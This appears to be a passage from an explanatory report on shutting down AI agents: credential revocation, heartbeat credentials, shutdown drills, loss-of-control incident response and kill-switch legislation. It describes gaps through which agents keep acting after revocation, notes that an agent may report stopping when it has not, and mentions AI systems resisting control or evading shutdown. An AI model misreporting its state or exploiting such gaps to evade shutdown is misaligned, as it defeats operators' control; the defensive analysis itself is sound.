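The method is also meant to avoid stopping too much. The delivery helper may also be working for a second shop, whose authority is still valid. Zhu and Wang would let it continue a job only if the second shop's authority is sufficient by itself and the system formally moves the job to that authority. Without these conditions, the helper could finish the retailer's work in the second shop's name. *VERA* (2026) addresses the related problem of revoking one link in a network of delegations without removing authority that an agent also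 holds from another valid source.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases on a local system that only imitated outside services. In both cases where they only cancelled the task, a delayed action still went through. It also went through when they ended the authority without setting up a block. When they did both, the system rejected the action, even after a restart. These results show that the mechanism can work as designed, but no real bank or cloud company took part.

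The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. The operator needs a complete list of the services the agent could reach, and each service must be able to block old authority and report accurately on what it has accepted. If even one service can't do this, the result remains unknown. The retailer would probably get a firm answer only from partners that had agreed in advance to support the method.

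A service can also receive a revocation without enforcing it. For *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways, which allow or refuse an agent's tool calls. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still confirmed that it had received and stored the revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total.

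The result was the same in all 30 repetitions on each of two separate sets of servers. The share was about half because of how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur. In another test, with a live agent, the faulty system allowed 344 calls after the revocation, and these made 145 changes to files and databases. When the connection worked, the agent made only 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateways refused them all.

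Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the revocation and a separate check has found no further changes to the files and databases. Even then, the result covers only the gateways and calls on the operator's list, and only for a fixed period.

Because revocation may arrive late, an operator can limit the damage in advance. South describes revocation along a chain of delegations as largely unsolved and suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. In one scenario in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), an agent makes 100 calls per unit of simulated time and has a credential that lasts 60 units. It could make 6,000 calls before the credential expired, but a limit of 50 operations would stop it within the first unit. A $5 payment and a $5,000 payment would each count as one operation, however, so the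 retailer would also need a spending limit.

### Credentials that expire unless renewed

Revoking a credential works only if notice of the revocation reaches every service that accepts it. If the credential has an expiry time, the issuer can instead refuse to renew it, and every service will stop accepting it at that time without needing a notice.

If the refusal comes at a random moment, the credential has on average half its life left. That is 12 hours for a one-day credential and five minutes for a ten-minute one. At 2.7 actions a minute, roughly the average implied by the log of the Hugging Face break-in, an agent could take nearly 2,000 more actions with the one-day credential and about 14 with the ten-minute one. In the worst case, just after a renewal, it could take twice as many.

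Website certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the right site, also expire sooner than they used to. They once lasted for years. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, partly because browsers can't rely on finding out when an issuer has revoked a certificate. Such frequent renewal is practical because software can do it automatically, as it could for agents. But even 47 days would be far too long for a credential that lets an agent spend money.

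*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes much shorter limits for groups of agents. The main agent produces a signed message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. A helper has to include a heartbeat whenever it uses a service, and the service rejects any that are more than about 30 seconds old. If the operator shuts down the main agent, the heartbeats stop and all its helpers lose access within 40 seconds. A service needs only the main agent's public key and a clock to check a heartbeat, so the shutdown works even if the service can't reach the issuer.

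In one test, Deochake shut down a main agent while five helpers were working. With ordinary one-hour credentials, the helpers made another 175 calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour, making about 14,000 calls at that rate. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In a larger test with 49 agents on four levels, all 48 agents below the top one lost access within 16 seconds. A helper in a smaller test kept its access for 8.16 seconds, slightly longer than the 8 seconds the design allowed.

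The 40-second limit holds only if clocks agree and nobody steals the main agent's signing key. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the limit for that service becomes 70 seconds. A thief with the key could keep producing heartbeats until someone told every service to stop trusting the key. Somebody also has to notice the misbehaviour and shut down the main agent. The retailer's payment would still go ahead unless the bank asked for a fresh heartbeat at six.

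Short-lived credentials have a drawback, because a fault at the issuer stops good agents too. If the issuer is down for an hour, every agent with a ten-minute credential loses access, compared with about 4% of agents with one-day credentials. Some will be halfway through a task, like the agent that had cancelled a traveller's hotel but not yet moved the flight. If agents renew their ten-minute credentials early, every five minutes, an outage of less than five minutes stops none of them. But once the issuer decides to stop renewing an agent's credential, the agent then keeps access for an average of seven and a half minutes instead of five.

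Heartbeats involve the same trade-off. Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats. Services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when the limit was 10 seconds.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an even stricter system, in which programs can run only while a hardware key is attached to the machine. When the researchers removed the key, the system killed all 16 programs that depended on it, the first within 0.3 seconds. But when 16 agents started at the same moment on another occasion, the key's replies got lost and all 16 halted, even though the key was genuine. A sensible compromise might be to use very short-lived credentials for payments and other risky actions, and longer-lived ones for reading public pages.

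### Practising a shutdown

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that factories and refineries have long had emergency shutdown systems. Unlike a refinery, which is confined to one site, an agent may have work spread across several companies. An operator is unlikely to know how much of that work a shutdown will reach until it has tried one.

The retailer could run a drill with harmless tasks. It could have its agent schedule a one-cent payment between two of the retailer's own accounts, queue an email to the retailer's own inbox and ask the delivery helper to write the time in a file every minute. A manager would then order a shutdown without warning the staff on duty. The retailer would record the time from the order to the last action by any part of the system. Staff should check the bank account, the inbox and the file themselves, because an agent may report that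 it has stopped when it hasn't.

The drill should include restarting the agent. Khan found that when a paused LangGraph run resumed, it repeated actions the agent had taken in the same step before asking for approval. A payment could therefore go out twice.

It should also test how the business copes without its agents. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt day-to-day operations and that organisations need a plan for it. Staff who know how to place orders by hand will find it easier to stop an agent when the evidence is still uncertain.

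### When nobody holds the switch

All these methods depend on someone who controls the agent's software or the services it uses. They can't stop an agent that runs an open-weight model on its operator's own hardware or on stolen machines. The bank can still reject the agent's credentials, but it can carry on wherever it doesn't need permission, for example by posting on open wikis.

Research on loss of control considers what governments could do in the most extreme cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers catastrophic incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system works against human control.

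He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These cut in automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. They can be effective because breaking the connection between the systems ends the problem. An AI system that resists might adapt, so he proposes measures that officials can escalate step by step. Officials would first increase monitoring and isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and finally shut down power supplies and factories.

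The harm rises just as steeply. A network shutdown could break supply chains, and a long power cut could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher would accept catastrophic damage at the last step only to prevent something even worse. Ending the shutdown would also be dangerous if dormant copies of the AI had survived, so officials would have to find and remove them first. He recommends preparing emergency supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because governments will be more willing to act if they expect the harm to be manageable.

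These proposals are meant for disasters, and nobody has tested the drastic ones. They would be far out of proportion for an agent that sends spam from someone's home.

Officials may not be able to cut off an agent's electricity in time. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it quickly. They would first have to find the machines, and if the companies involved refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Even then, cutting the grid connection might not stop the agent, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues consider a power cut most useful for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. An agent spread across thousands of stolen home computers would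 not fit that description.

### Legal duties to be able to stop an agent

The clearest duty is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, but the duty wouldn't cover most agents that post on websites. The article doesn't specify whether a stop must also reach helpers at other companies. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

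US members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Huxiu, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend access to them and shut them down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps if an AI system had killed at least ten people, caused more than $100 million in losses or tried to evade its own shutdown controls.

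Huxiu's contributor sees a dilemma in these conditions. If officials wait for deaths or losses, they act too late to prevent them, but if they act on the first odd signal, they may cut off services people depend on. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that it's still dangerously unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

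The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). California has begun to set its own guardrails, but the CalMatters commentary *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026) argues that the state needs to go further.

Most of this debate is about the companies that develop AI models. A developer could cut the purchasing agent off from its model at noon, but the payment would still go out at six unless the bank cancelled it.
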